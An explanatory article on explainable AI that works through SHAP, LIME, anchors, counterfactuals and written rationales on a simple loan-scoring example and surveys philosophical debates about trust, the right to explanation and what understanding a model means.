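# Explainable AI: its goals, how understanding is measured, and the sociotechnical critique

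## What is explainable AI, and what do its explanations look like?

Explainable AI (XAI) is a research field that develops methods for making the outputs of AI systems understandable to people, usually so that they can trust, correct or challenge those outputs. An output may be a diagnosis, a credit score, a label on a photograph or a paragraph of text. An explanation may be a list of numbers, a rule, a statement of what would have changed the output, or a few sentences of prose.

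Definitions of explainable AI (XAI) differ in how much they emphasize the person receiving the explanation. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) describes XAI as research that develops and applies algorithms for explaining the outputs of AI systems. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2019) defines an explainable AI as one that, for a given audience, produces details or reasons that make its functioning clear or easy to understand. Under this second definition, a printout that explains a model to its engineers may not explain it to a patient.

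### Why learned models are opaque

A programmer who writes a rule for granting loans knows what the rule is. A machine learning model instead gets its rule from training, which adjusts the numbers inside the model, called parameters, until its outputs fit past examples. The resulting rule is spread across the parameters. A random forest combines the outputs of many decision trees, and a deep neural network passes its input through many layers of arithmetic, with millions of parameters or more. An engineer can read every parameter and still be unable to say why the model approved one applicant and rejected another.

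Secrecy is a separate obstacle from opacity. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, list the reasons a company may have for withholding its algorithm: to guard trade secrets, to protect other people's privacy, and to stop applicants from gaming the system. A court order or a change of policy could end the secrecy, but it would not make an opaque model easier to understand. If a bank published every parameter of its neural network, its customers would hardly understand the network any better. A company can also keep a simple, easily understood formula secret.

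### From MYCIN to language models

Explanation was easier when people wrote the rules. In the 1970s, a Stanford group developed MYCIN, a program that advised physicians on infections using if-then rules supplied by experts. Its explanations began as a debugging aid. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a chapter by the program's makers, the first version had a command that displayed the current rule in the programming language LISP. The group then noticed that showing the rule in English would partly justify the question on the screen to a physician. By 1975 the command had become two, WHY and HOW.

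Scott, Clancey and colleagues, in *Methods for Generating Explanations*, reproduce a consultation that shows MYCIN's WHY and HOW commands in use. MYCIN displays a question about whether a patient caught an infection in hospital, and the physician types WHY. The program displays the reason for the question, which is to help determine the category of the organism. It then lists three facts already established about the organism and the rule it is trying to apply: given those facts, an infection caught outside hospital would be strong evidence (0.8 on MYCIN's scale of certainty) for one family of bacteria. Typing WHY again moves up to the next goal, the identity of the organism. Typing HOW moves down to the evidence for an established fact, and for one such fact the program's whole answer is "You said so", with the number of the question. MYCIN could produce these explanations because it kept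 a record of each goal and rule it tried, and because its rules used a library of only 60 building blocks, each with an English template.

A learned model has no such rules to print. Researchers were already working on ways to understand neural networks in the 1990s. In 2004, van Lent, Fisher and Mancuso used the name "explainable artificial intelligence" in *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence System for Small-unit Tactical Behavior* for a system meant to explain the behaviour of computer-controlled characters in military simulations and games. They cited medical programs as the precedent. The field grew large only later. In 2016, a team at the University of Washington published LIME, a method for explaining single predictions of any classifier. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, had meanwhile planned its own explainable AI programme, which ran from 2017 to 2021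 (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021).

The programme funded eleven teams to build explainable systems and a twelfth to study the psychology of explanation. In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, Gunning and Aha describe its three technical strategies: changing deep networks so that they learn features people can recognise, training models whose structure people can read, and experimenting on a finished model from outside to infer a simpler approximation of it. They give LIME as an example of the third. Publications multiplied around the same time, and Barredo Arrieta and colleagues date the wider research community's interest to 2017.

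With language models, explanations again took the form of English sentences. The survey *Towards Transparent AI* (2025) describes an early system, WT5, that learned to write an explanation alongside each prediction, but needed many human-written explanations to train on. Today's large language models write explanations on request. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) calls a model's accounts of its own decisions self-explanations.

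### A refused loan, explained five ways

Suppose a bank scores loan applicants on two inputs. The score is the applicant's income in tens of thousands of euros minus her number of late payments, and the bank approves anyone who scores 2 or more. One applicant, who has not seen the formula, earns 30,000 euros and has two late payments. Her score is 3 − 2 = 1, so the bank refuses her. The average applicant earns 40,000 euros, has one late payment and scores 3. Real credit models are seldom this simple, but this one lets the reader work out every explanation by hand.

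**SHAP.** A feature attribution gives each input a number for how much it contributed to the output. The best-known method of this kind is SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, took from game theory, where the Shapley value divides a payoff among players who earned it together. Here the inputs are the players, and the payoff is the distance between this applicant's score and the average one. The contribution of input *j* is

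$$\phi_j(x)=\sum_{J\subseteq\{1,\dots,d\}\setminus\{j\}}\frac{|J|!\,(d-|J|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(J\cup\{j\},x)-v(J,x)\bigr]$$

In this formula, *x* stands for the applicant's inputs and *d* for the number of inputs, here two. *J* is any set of inputs that leaves out *j*, including the empty set, and |*J*| is its size. The exclamation mark is the factorial (3! = 3 × 2 × 1, and 0! = 1). The term *v*(*J*, *x*) is the model's average output when the inputs in *J* are fixed at this applicant's values and the others vary as they do among applicants at large. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) describes this version of *v* as widely used. The square bracket is the change in the average output when her *j*-th value is also fixed. The fraction weights these changes so that the sum is their average over every order in which the inputs could be fixed.

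Her two inputs, income and late payments, can be added in two orders. Before either is added, the expected score is 3. Adding her income first lowers it to 2, and adding her late payments next lowers it to 1. In the other order, her late payments lower it from 3 to 2 and her income lowers it from 2 to 1. Each input lowers the expected score by 1 in both orders, so SHAP gives each a value of −1, and her score is 3 − 1 − 1 = 1.

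Lundberg and Lee proved that, given a definition of what it means for an input to be missing, only one way of dividing the output among the inputs meets three conditions. The contributions must add up to the output, a missing input must contribute zero, and an input's contribution must not fall when the model changes so that the input's effect grows or stays the same. The contributions still depend on the comparison population. If that population earned 30,000 euros on average, her income would contribute nothing.

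**LIME.** Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, started from the idea that a model too complicated to describe as a whole may be simple in the neighbourhood of one case. LIME generates variations on the case, runs each through the model and records the output. It gives the variations closest to the original the most weight, and fits a simple model, normally a linear one with few terms, to the results. In symbols, it looks for the simple model *g* that makes

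$$\sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z)\bigr)^2$$

small while keeping *g* short enough to read. Here *f* is the original model, *z* runs over the variations, and the weight π<sub>x</sub>(*z*) shrinks as *z* gets further from the real case *x*.

For texts, the variations are copies with some words missing. Ribeiro and colleagues tried LIME on a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy on unseen posts. For one post, the words that contributed most to the prediction included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject.

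In the loan example, LIME can vary the two numbers directly, and it returns a slope of +1 for every 10,000 euros of income and −1 for every late payment. The fit is exact because the bank's formula is linear. If the formula were curved, the slopes would describe only applicants much like her. When a model is linear and its inputs are independent, each SHAP value equals the slope times the difference between her value and the average. That gives 1 × (3 − 4) = −1 for income and −1 × (2 − 1) = −1 for late payments.

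**Anchors.** In *Anchors*, the same three researchers, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), later proposed explanations in the form of rules. An anchor is a set of conditions under which the prediction stays the same almost regardless of the other inputs. Its precision is the share of cases meeting the conditions that get the same prediction, and its coverage is the share of all cases that meet them. The search starts from an empty rule, adds one condition at a time and tests each candidate on sampled cases until the precision passes a threshold, which they set at 95%.

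For the refused applicant, "two or more late payments" cannot be an anchor if many people with that record earn enough to pass. Adding a condition on income gives the rule "if income is below 40,000 euros and there are two or more late payments, refuse", which has a precision of 100% because nobody who meets both conditions can reach a score of 2. On data from the lending website Lending Club, with a model made of 400 decision trees, one anchor needed only a single condition. If the FICO score (a standard American credit rating) was 649 or less, the model predicted that the loan would go bad.

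**Counterfactuals.** A counterfactual explanation describes how the input would have to differ for the output to change. Wachter and colleagues introduced the idea as a way to explain automated decisions without describing the algorithm. In their example, someone refused a loan on an income of £30,000 would have received it on £45,000. The applicant at the imaginary bank can get two such explanations. With an income of 40,000 euros, she would have scored 4 − 2 = 2, and the bank would have approved her. With one fewer late payment, she would have scored 3 − 1 = 2 and also been approved.

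Both counterfactuals are true. The usual method is to find the smallest change that flips the decision, but comparing changes requires someone to decide how many euros equal one late payment. Wachter and colleagues left that measure open. They suggested that several counterfactuals will often be more useful than the single nearest one, and that the choice among them should depend partly on which inputs a person can change.

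**Written rationales.** The remaining kind of explanation is prose. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) defines these *natural language explanations* as free-text rationales for a prediction that may contain information beyond the input. If the bank had a language model assess the file and justify the result, the applicant might read: "We declined this application because the applicant's income is modest and her two late payments suggest that she could struggle to keep up with instalments." The remark about instalments goes beyond the input, since neither her file nor the formula contains it.

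Some systems produce the answer and the rationale one after the other, and others generate them together. A more constrained method is to compute a feature attribution first and then put it into words, such as "Your income lowered your score by one point, and so did your late payments." *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) compares these verbalised attributions with rationales that a model writes itself. Both read as ordinary English, so a recipient may not know which kind she has been given.

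### What an explanation is an explanation of

SHAP, LIME, anchors and counterfactuals are all post-hoc explanations, meaning that a separate method produces them after the fact without changing the model. Most of these methods can work on any model, because they only need to submit inputs and read outputs. The alternative is an inherently interpretable model, which is simple enough that a person can follow how it computes its output. The bank's formula is one, since anyone who sees it can work out any applicant's score. Lundberg and Lee note that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself. A language model's rationale fits this division less neatly, because the same model gives the answer and writes the explanation. In another line of research, mechanistic interpretability, researchers try to work out what the internal parts of a neural network compute.

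Researchers also distinguish local explanations, which cover one output, from global explanations, which cover the model's overall behaviour. The two −1s are local because they apply to one applicant. The same formula would give someone with an income of 60,000 euros and a clean record +2 for income and +1 for late payments. Ribeiro and colleagues tried to build a global explanation from local ones by selecting a small set of representative cases and showing the LIME explanation for each. An anchor is also local, but its conditions state which other cases it applies to.

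Explaining a model is also different from explaining the world. Martens and colleagues distinguish asking why the system denied an applicant credit from asking why she is not creditworthy. The formula explains the denial, but it doesn't show that late payments cause people to default, or that this applicant would have defaulted. Wachter and colleagues give the example of a person who trusts somebody more for being a Capricorn. The star sign explains the person's belief but has no bearing on whether that belief is true.

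Answering even the first question can require looking beyond the model. Martens and colleagues note that an AI system usually surrounds its models with business rules, blacklists and other logic that turns predictions into actions. At the imaginary bank, the formula only produces a score of 1, and the loan is refused because the cut-off is 2. A sociotechnical system is a technology together with the people, rules, organisations and interests through which it has its effects. For this loan, the system includes the formula, the managers who chose the cut-off, the firms that reported the late payments and the staff who handle complaints.

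## What are explanations supposed to achieve?

When a bank uses a formula to refuse a loan, the applicant, the loan officer, the engineer who maintains the formula and the regulator who inspects the bank may all ask why. Their purposes differ, so an explanation that helps one can be useless to another. Companies and policymakers have nonetheless tended to call for explainability in general, as a quality that every AI system should have. Critics reply that explanation is only a means to other ends, and that many of those ends can be achieved better in other ways.

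### Who wants an explanation, and for what?

For people who use a system's output, the usual aim of an explanation is trust. A loan officer who sees a score of 1, for example, has to decide whether to act on it. Ribeiro and colleagues titled their LIME paper *Why Should I Trust You?*, and *A Means-End Account of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Buchholz, 2022) gives trust in the system as LIME's purpose.

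Developers want explanations to help them find faults in a model. LIME, for example, exposed the newsgroup classifier's reliance on irrelevant words, which its high accuracy had hidden. An engineer can use such an explanation even if no customer could follow it.

According to *Does Explainable AI Have Moral Value?* (Brand and Nannini, 2023), policymakers treat explainable AI as a way to audit algorithms, detect errors and bias, and check whether companies meet their legal obligations. These aims overlap with two others, fairness and accountability. Checking for fairness means looking for decisions based on forbidden grounds such as race, or on proxies for them such as an address. Accountability requires a person who can give the reasons for a decision and answer for it if the reasons are bad.

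People affected by a decision want agency, meaning some control over what happens to them. Buchholz imagines Anne, who believes that a bank refused her because her salary is too low, when the real reason is that her application contained transposed digits. She might look for a better-paid job, but if she knew the real reason, she would go back to the bank to correct the error.

One explanation rarely serves all these aims. The bank's engineer could see from the two SHAP values of −1 that the formula was working as designed, but the applicant could not learn from them whether the bank had counted her late payments correctly. A regulator looking for discrimination would need results for thousands of applicants. The aims can also conflict. An applicant who learns exactly how the score works may find a way to raise it without becoming more likely to repay, which helps her but harms the bank.

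Research communities have divided along similar lines. Brand and Nannini find that machine learning researchers produce mathematical methods that often mean little to non-experts. Researchers in human-computer interaction study what people find intelligible, and can favour explanations that feel intuitive but miss the model's real logic. Policymakers demand explanations without specifying what would make one sufficient.

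### Explicability as a principle of AI ethics

In 2018 and 2019, explanation also became a moral principle. *A Unified Framework of Five Principles for AI in Society* (Floridi and Cowls, 2019) adopts four principles from medical ethics: do good, avoid harm, respect autonomy and act justly. It adds a fifth, "explicability", which covers both how a system works and who is responsible for the way it works. Explicability supports the other four because people need to know how a system would act in their place to judge whether it does good or harm, and to decide sensibly whether to delegate a choice to it.

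Companies and campaign groups made similar commitments. Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, collects several. Google promised "relevant explanations", Microsoft's chief executive Satya Nadella called for "intelligible machines", and the Public Voice, a civil-society group, said everyone has a right to know the basis of an AI decision that concerns them. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *The Global Landscape of AI Ethics Guidelines*, examined 84 sets of guidelines and found that transparency was the most common principle, appearing in 73.

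The guidelines in that count used the same word but differed over what organisations should disclose, to whom and why. Robbins points out that a company can be open about its training data and still be unable to explain a single decision.

Mittelstadt (2019), one of the researchers who proposed counterfactual explanations, argued in *Principles Alone Cannot Guarantee Ethical AI* that even real agreement on principles would do little to ensure ethical AI. Principles work in medicine, he wrote, because doctors share an aim, owe duties to their patients, inherit professional norms and methods for applying them, and face penalties for violating those norms. AI developers lack most of this. An engineer at the bank may sincerely endorse explicability, but she still has to decide how much to tell the applicant, whose interests may conflict with her employer's.

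### From explanation to trust

Much of the case for explainable AI starts from the claim that opaque models lack a quality, which researchers call interpretability, explainability or transparency. It then claims that a method such as SHAP supplies this quality, and that the quality produces something people care about, usually trust. Each of these claims needs more support than it usually gets.

The first step depends on the term "interpretable", which has no agreed definition. SHAP adds some numbers but leaves the bank's model as complicated as it was. Whether this makes the model interpretable depends on whether the word means that a person can follow the computation, predict the next output, or merely feel better informed. Until someone chooses a meaning, nobody can test whether SHAP has made the model interpretable.

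A good explanation may also fail to produce trust. Suppose a loan officer understands why the system rejected an applicant. For the applicant to trust the decision, the officer must pass the explanation on, and the applicant must accept it as a justification. She may understand that she was refused because of two late payments but think this unfair, because she paid late only when her employer failed to pay her. The explanation would then improve her understanding of the system but reduce her trust in it. People can also trust a system without any explanation. Most passengers could not describe an airliner's control system, but they board because of the industry's safety record and the authorities that inspect it.

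Even if explanations reliably raised trust, that might be the wrong result. Trust in AI advice is useful when it leads to calibrated reliance, which means following the system when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Suppose a model recommends approving or refusing each of 100 loan applications and is right about 80. The table gives invented figures for a loan officer who works with no explanations, with explanations that make every recommendation sound convincing, and with explanations that help her spot errors. With only two options, overriding a wrong recommendation always produces the right decision.

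| Explanations | Right recommendations followed (of 80) | Wrong recommendations followed (of 20) | All recommendations followed | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 10 | 80 | 80 |
| Convincing | 76 | 19 | 95 | 77 |
| Error-revealing | 74 | 4 | 78 | 90 |

The convincing explanations raise the officer's trust the most but make her decisions worse, while the error-revealing ones slightly lower her overall trust and make her decisions much better. A vendor who wants banks to adopt the model and a bank that wants to make good loans would therefore choose different explanations. The underlying problem also occurs outside this example. *Accuracy is not all you need!* (Buijsman, 2026) reviews experiments in which people relied on AI advice too much and others in which they relied on it too little.

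### The case for dropping interpretability as a goal

Buchholz cites Lipton on the disagreement over what explanations should achieve. In 2018, Lipton objected that the demand for interpretability combined different motives that occasionally conflict. Krishnan drew a more radical conclusion in *Against Interpretability* (2020), arguing that interpretability is only a means and that talking about it hides people's actual goals. Once people name those goals, they can look for other ways to reach them.

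Buijsman sets out three goals of explanation that Krishnan considers. The first is justification, because a decision-maker needs grounds for believing an output. Krishnan answers that a reliable track record provides them. The second is preventing discrimination. A bank can compare outcomes across groups and correct disparities without knowing how the model works. The third is reconciling a person's judgement with a conflicting output, for which Krishnan thinks it is enough to know which features the system considered.

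In medicine, the same reasoning can make a demand for explanation look harmful. London, another critic whom Buijsman discusses, notes that doctors have often used treatments without understanding why they work. If a hospital chooses an explainable system that misses more diseases, its patients' health suffers. This argument assumes that explainable systems are less accurate, but Buijsman cites several studies that found no clear trade-off between explainability and accuracy.

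Krishnan's answer on discrimination works well for regulators but less well for individuals. Comparing approval rates can show that a bank treats one group worse, but not whether a particular applicant's group membership affected her case.

Buijsman defends explanation even on the assumption that only outcomes matter. He argues that a model's accuracy differs from the accuracy of the decisions people make with it. If 80 of a model's 100 loan recommendations are right, a loan officer who cannot tell which ones are wrong may reject some of the right ones and end up less accurate than the model. Mistakes also need correcting afterwards, and an applicant who accepts the bank's facts but disputes its reasoning needs to know what that reasoning was.

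Buijsman admits that feature attributions and counterfactuals have done little or nothing to improve people's performance in experiments. He suggests that those methods failed to make the systems understandable, so the results are weak evidence about what real understanding would do. This argument protects the ideal of explanation by conceding that the common methods fall short of it. He also points to a few studies in which overreliance fell and performance improved when researchers tailored the explanations to the task, so that people could check the system more easily. He concedes, however, that if an opaque system still led to better results despite these difficulties, nobody could object to it based on outcomes alone.

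### Which decisions call for an explanation?

Robbins argues that the need for an explanation depends on the decision, whatever technology produced it. He demands a reason when his daughter hits her brother but not when she suddenly starts to dance, and it would be silly to require that all children be "explicable". Similarly, a refused loan calls for an explanation whether a clerk or a neural network refused it, but a move in the board game Go does not.

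A principle that covered all AI would therefore obstruct harmless uses. Robbins gives the example of a system that listens to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. It was 93% accurate, compared with 73% for human operators, and 30 seconds faster on average. He argues that it cannot do harm, because an operator without it would have missed the same cases. But in a footnote he acknowledges the worry that operators may come to assume there is no cardiac arrest unless the system reports one. If they do, the system can cause harm, so the risk depends on how people respond to the system as well as on its task.

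For decisions that do call for an explanation, Robbins sees a catch-22. Someone has to compare the explanation with a list of acceptable considerations. A bank should reject its model's decision to refuse an applicant because of her height and the complexion of her neighbours, but it can accept an approval based on her low debts and an income that is high relative to her rent. But he argues that a bank with such a list could write the rule itself and would not need machine learning.

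This argument overlooks the difference between knowing which factors should count and knowing how much each should count. The bank may be certain that income and late payments are relevant and that race is not, but not know whether one late payment should cancel out 3,000 or 10,000 euros of income. Machine learning can help answer that using records of past loans. The bank could train an inherently interpretable model on acceptable inputs only, which would give it a rule that people can read, with weights learned from data. That escapes the catch-22, but without any post-hoc explanation.

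Robbins (2025), in *When is Explainable AI Useful?*, argues that post-hoc explanations have no ethical value when someone can verify the output independently. If a system labels a mole cancerous, for example, a biopsy will show whether it is right. Other outputs, such as a hiring algorithm's choice of the best candidate, cannot be verified, because reasonable people disagree about the criteria and the rejected candidates never get to show how they would have done.

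An explanation would matter most in these unverifiable cases, but Robbins thinks post-hoc methods fail there. He compares them to an outside committee that guesses a hiring committee's reasons from the applications and the result, without speaking to its members. He does think post-hoc methods can be useful for research. If a cancer classifier seems to rely on an unexpected feature of moles, scientists can test whether the feature matters, even if the explanation was only roughly right.

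The biopsy example covers only one kind of error. Doctors take samples from moles that look suspicious, so if the system labels a melanoma harmless, there may be no biopsy to correct it. A rough explanation can also have ethical value for the same reason it has scientific value, which is that it only has to point people to the right test. If it suggests that the bank's model uses addresses as a stand-in for race, an auditor can change the address on an application, rerun the model and see whether the answer changes.

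### Choosing an explanation by its purpose

Buchholz agrees with Krishnan that explanation is a means, and turns the point into a method for choosing explanations. He asks what someone wants to explain (the topic), to whom (the stakeholder), why (the goal) and how (the instrument). Explainable AI is then the search for instruments that explain a given topic to a given stakeholder for a given goal. In his view, people ought to adopt an instrument if and only if it furthers that end.

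The right explanation depends on the topic as well as the stakeholder. Buchholz describes a loan applicant who needs one explanation of why the bank refused her and another of how the system works internally, which she asks about because she is interested in machine learning.

A good explanation of one topic does not serve every goal. A counterfactual may correctly describe how an applicant's income affected the model's output but still be bad advice, because it ignores causal relationships in the world. If she changes jobs to earn more, she may lose the long record of steady employment that the model also rewards.

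Buchholz turns the vague demand for explainability into something researchers can test. Experiments must still determine whether a particular instrument achieves its goal, and his account does not rank the goals. A bank that only wanted fewer complaints could follow his rule by sending soothing letters. Explaining what is wrong with those letters requires a moral argument about what people owe one another.

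### A right for the applicant, a duty for the officer

Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, makes such an argument on behalf of the people affected by decisions. One of her cases is IMPACT, a model that Washington, D.C., introduced in 2009 to evaluate teachers. Schools fired teachers partly because of its outputs, and the teachers could find nobody to explain why. Sarah Bax, a mathematics teacher, asked how officials could justify judging people by a measure they could not explain.

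Vredenburgh calls the interest at stake informed self-advocacy. It is the ability to influence the rules, plan one's conduct around them, and get mistakes and unfairness corrected. She thinks this interest is weighty in hierarchical institutions that people cannot reasonably avoid, such as courts and the firms that control jobs and credit. The interest supports a right to explanation only if explanations also protect it better than the alternatives do, without imposing too great a burden.

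To show that the alternatives are worse, Vredenburgh describes Kyle Behm, who applied for a series of low-skill jobs and got none. A friend told him that he had scored "red" on a personality test. This was evidence of possible discrimination, and his father, a retired lawyer, used it to file a complaint. Vredenburgh asks what would have happened if Kyle's father had not been a lawyer. Most applicants could not tell from a test score whether the employer had done anything objectionable. They would need to know why the employer considered the score relevant.

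To limit the burden of providing explanations, Vredenburgh requires only a general description of the rules and the reasons for them, along with reliable information about what causes the results the rules reward. The imaginary bank would have to describe its formula and cut-off, say why it counts late payments and tell applicants what generally helps people repay loans. SHAP values would provide little of this. For very complex models, Vredenburgh relies on techniques that approximate the model with a simpler one. She also requires explanations to be true, so her argument about the burden depends on how accurate those approximations are.

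In *No right to an explanation*, Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) argue that in most cases there is no such right, because its most plausible versions are superfluous, impossible to satisfy, or worse than other ways of securing the same goods. They accept that sometimes only an explanation would catch an unjustified decision, but consider those cases too rare and scattered to support a right. The dispute is therefore partly empirical, since it depends on how often explanations would expose errors that audits and other checks miss. Whether existing law grants a right to explanation is a separate question.

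Brand and Nannini start from the duties of the person making the decision. Following the philosopher Christine Korsgaard, they hold that moral duties exist between people who could in principle trade places. A business owner who demands that a bank judge her application on its merits must accept that the bank's employee could demand the same if their roles were reversed. An AI system cannot trade places with anyone, so the duty stays with the human who uses it. The employee fulfils it by acting on reasons she has considered and accepted. If her only reason is the AI's output, she does not fulfil it, because she is acting as the system's instrument.

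On this view, explanations matter because they give the employee reasons she can adopt or reject. Robbins likewise thinks the explanation should go first to the person using the system, because an applicant who learns that her debt-to-income ratio counted against her usually cannot judge whether it should have.

Krishnan's point about track records poses a problem for this view. A doctor acts on a blood test without knowing the chemistry, and nobody calls her the laboratory's instrument. Brand and Nannini could answer that the doctor uses the test as one fact in her own reasoning, while an officer who follows a recommendation to refuse a loan leaves the reasoning to the system. Buijsman similarly advises against systems whose output is nearly the decision itself, but would allow opaque AI in supporting roles that leave a person able to explain the decision without referring to the system.

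### Does explanation matter if no outcome improves?

Suppose two banks use the same formula, make the same decisions and correct the same mistakes, but the first truthfully explains each refusal while the second sends only the result. Suppose also that none of the first bank's applicants happens to gain anything from the explanation. If explanation is only a means to better outcomes, the banks are equally good, and the second has saved some money.

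Buijsman, discussing arguments for a right to explanation by Vredenburgh and others, writes that it matters whether people could steer outcomes themselves, even when the outcomes are identical. Vredenburgh opens with Josef K., the character in Kafka's *The Trial* whom the authorities arrest and eventually execute without ever telling him the charge. The proceedings would have wronged K. even if he had been guilty of something and a proper court would have reached the same verdict. Similarly, people value the chance to appeal, although most of them never use it.

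This value requires a real chance of influence. If the first bank's applicants had nobody to complain to and no way of changing their records, they would know more than the second bank's applicants but would have no more influence. The duty Brand and Nannini describe depends less on what the applicant can do, because it concerns how the officer decides. An officer who weighed the reasons has treated the applicant differently from one who clicked "accept", even if both refused the application.

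Both arguments also require the explanation to be true. Vredenburgh regards false explanations as useless or harmful, and Brand and Nannini hold that the moral value of explainable AI depends on truthful accounts of how the system reached its output. If the second bank had a language model write a warm, fluent but false account of each refusal, its applicants might feel just as respected as the first bank's, but the accounts would be worthless by either standard.

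## What would it mean to understand a model?

A bank can give a rejected applicant a true account of its decision, such as a record of every calculation in its neural network, and she may still not understand the decision. Philosophers disagree about what she lacks, and about whether an account has to be true to give someone understanding. The debate is young, and Beisbart (October 2026) writes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence* that the study of AI and knowledge is not yet an established philosophical field.

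### Understanding without a true explanation

On the traditional view, understanding why something happened means having a true explanation of it. The philosopher Duncan Pritchard imagines a man who believes vandals burned down his house, when the cause was faulty wiring. The man does not understand why it burned down, because his explanation is false.

The imaginary bank's formula passes this test easily. The applicant, the loan officer and the developer can all have a true explanation of her score, so on the traditional view they all understand the refusal. But one true explanation of the refusal does not tell them everything they need to know. The applicant needs to know what to change, the officer whether to override the result, and the developer whether the formula works properly for other customers.

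In *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Páez argues that nobody can give a true explanation, in the traditional sense, of a decision made by an opaque model such as a neural network, or trace the model's successes and failures to particular paths through the network. He concludes that researchers should stop requiring explanations to be true and aim directly at understanding.

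Part of this argument goes too far. Páez points to the randomness that engineers introduce during training, but once training is over, they can usually record every step by which the network scored an applicant. That record would be true, but it would run to millions of steps, too many for any person to follow.

Páez's positive proposal survives this objection. He observes that people often gain understanding from things that are inaccurate or are not explanations at all. A subway map distorts the distances between stations, but passengers can find their way with it because it shows the right lines and intersections. A mechanical model of the solar system can help someone understand why planets sometimes seem to move backwards, even if they cannot put the reason into words. Páez calls such representations "true enough" for a purpose, a phrase he takes from the philosopher Catherine Elgin.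 For an opaque AI model, he favours a simpler model that approximates it, such as a small decision tree. The simpler model should match the original well, come with a clear statement of its limits, and be easy for its intended users to follow.

Páez thinks that knowing which inputs go with which outputs, which he calls functional understanding, is not enough. Sokol and Flach (2021), in *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, illustrate a similar idea with a light switch. Someone who knows only that the switch turns on the bulb can operate it, but someone who understands the circuit can apply that knowledge to many other circuits. Páez worries that a pattern in past data may not hold in future data, and that a person with only functional understanding cannot tell when it will fail. A person who knew only how accurate the model had been before also could not assign responsibility for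 a harmful decision.

A loan applicant may need to know only what would change the decision. If she learns that an income of 40,000 euros would get her approved, she can act on that without knowing how the model works, provided the bank keeps the same model. A loan officer with an unusual customer needs to know more, including where the simple model used to explain the original stops matching it. The developer has to judge whether the model's patterns will still hold after a recession, which requires some understanding of how the model works.

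### Understanding as a set of abilities

Speith, Crook and colleagues (2024), in *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, describe understanding an AI system in terms of what a person can do with regard to it. They want a useful working concept and do not claim to say what understanding ultimately is. They set four criteria for this concept. It should draw on research from the relevant disciplines, cover the different forms of understanding that different situations require, be something researchers can turn into a measure, and clarify how understanding contributes to goals such as fairness.

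They then propose six groups of abilities, which the table applies to the bank.

| Ability | Example |
|---|---|
| Recognising what an output means | The applicant sees that a score of 1 is below the cut-off of 2 |
| Assessing whether something about the system is inadequate | The officer notices that a refusal makes no sense for a customer with large savings |
| Predicting what the system will do | The applicant works out that she would score 2 with an income of 40,000 euros |
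| Intervening to get a different result | The applicant finds a better-paid job, or the developer changes how much late payments count |
| Explaining how a result came about | The officer tells the applicant how her income and late payments produced her score |
| Designing a system that meets given requirements | The developer builds a model that is accurate enough and treats groups fairly |

The abilities lower in the table tend to be more demanding, although Speith and colleagues put intervening and explaining on the same level. A more demanding ability is not always more useful, since the applicant does not need to design a scoring system. Someone can also have a more demanding ability without having the simpler ones. A developer who knows little about lending may be able to explain exactly how the model computed a score but be unable to assess whether the refusal was reasonable.

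The account also makes moral demands more specific. Speith and colleagues apply it to Vredenburgh's informed self-advocacy. They argue that planning around the rules requires a person to predict and intervene, while holding decision-makers accountable requires her to assess the decision, possibly with help from someone who can explain the reasons for it. Telling the applicant to earn 10,000 euros more would therefore help her plan but not judge whether the bank had treated her fairly.

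Krishnan, who wants to drop interpretability as a goal, objects that interpretability more plausibly results in abilities than consists in them. A developer who loses her voice can no longer explain the model aloud, but she still understands it. People can also seem to have an ability without understanding anything. An officer might recite the developer's explanation, or guess correctly because the system has only two possible outputs. Speith and colleagues reply that reciting doesn't count as explaining, nor guessing as predicting, and that researchers can detect both by asking people to rephrase an explanation or predict the output for a range of altered cases. Stuart (2025), in *A New Account of Pragmatic Understanding*, sets a stricter condition by requiring skills instead of abilities. The person must also be responsible for having those skills, which would seem to exclude a lucky guesser.

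Someone can reliably predict a model's decisions and still hold a false belief about how it makes them. Suppose the officer thinks the model penalises renters, when it really penalises late payments, and that at this branch the renters are also the customers who pay late. The officer will predict refusals accurately but give applicants the wrong reason. Only cases that separate the two factors, such as a renter who has always paid on time, would reveal the mistake.

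### Can an explanation be both faithful and simple?

Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, argue that post-hoc explanations of complex models face a dilemma. A detailed technical account can be faithful, meaning that it closely matches what the model actually computes, but most people cannot follow it. A simplified account is easier to follow, but it leaves out or misrepresents what the model does, and can give people a false sense of understanding. If a simple account were perfectly faithful, the original model would be unnecessary. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made this last point in 2019 as part of her case for inherently interpretable models.

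Afroogh and colleagues also put the argument formally. Let *M*<sub>1</sub> be an opaque model and *M*<sub>2</sub> a simpler model meant to explain it. If *M*<sub>2</sub> matches *M*<sub>1</sub> completely and faithfully, then *M*<sub>1</sub> is no longer opaque and needs no separate explanation. If *M*<sub>2</sub> falls short, the relationship between the two models is opaque, and explaining it requires a third model, *M*<sub>3</sub>. If *M*<sub>3</sub> also falls short, it requires *M*<sub>4</sub>, and so on without end.

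The endless series of models is the weakest part of this argument. A subway map doesn't match the tunnels exactly, but passengers don't need a second map to explain it, because they can check it by taking the train. Similarly, a bank can run the same applications through both models and count how often they agree. Afroogh and colleagues also define a complete explanation as one with "sufficient detail", and what is sufficient depends on the purpose. An explanation could be detailed enough for the applicant but far too simple to replace the model.

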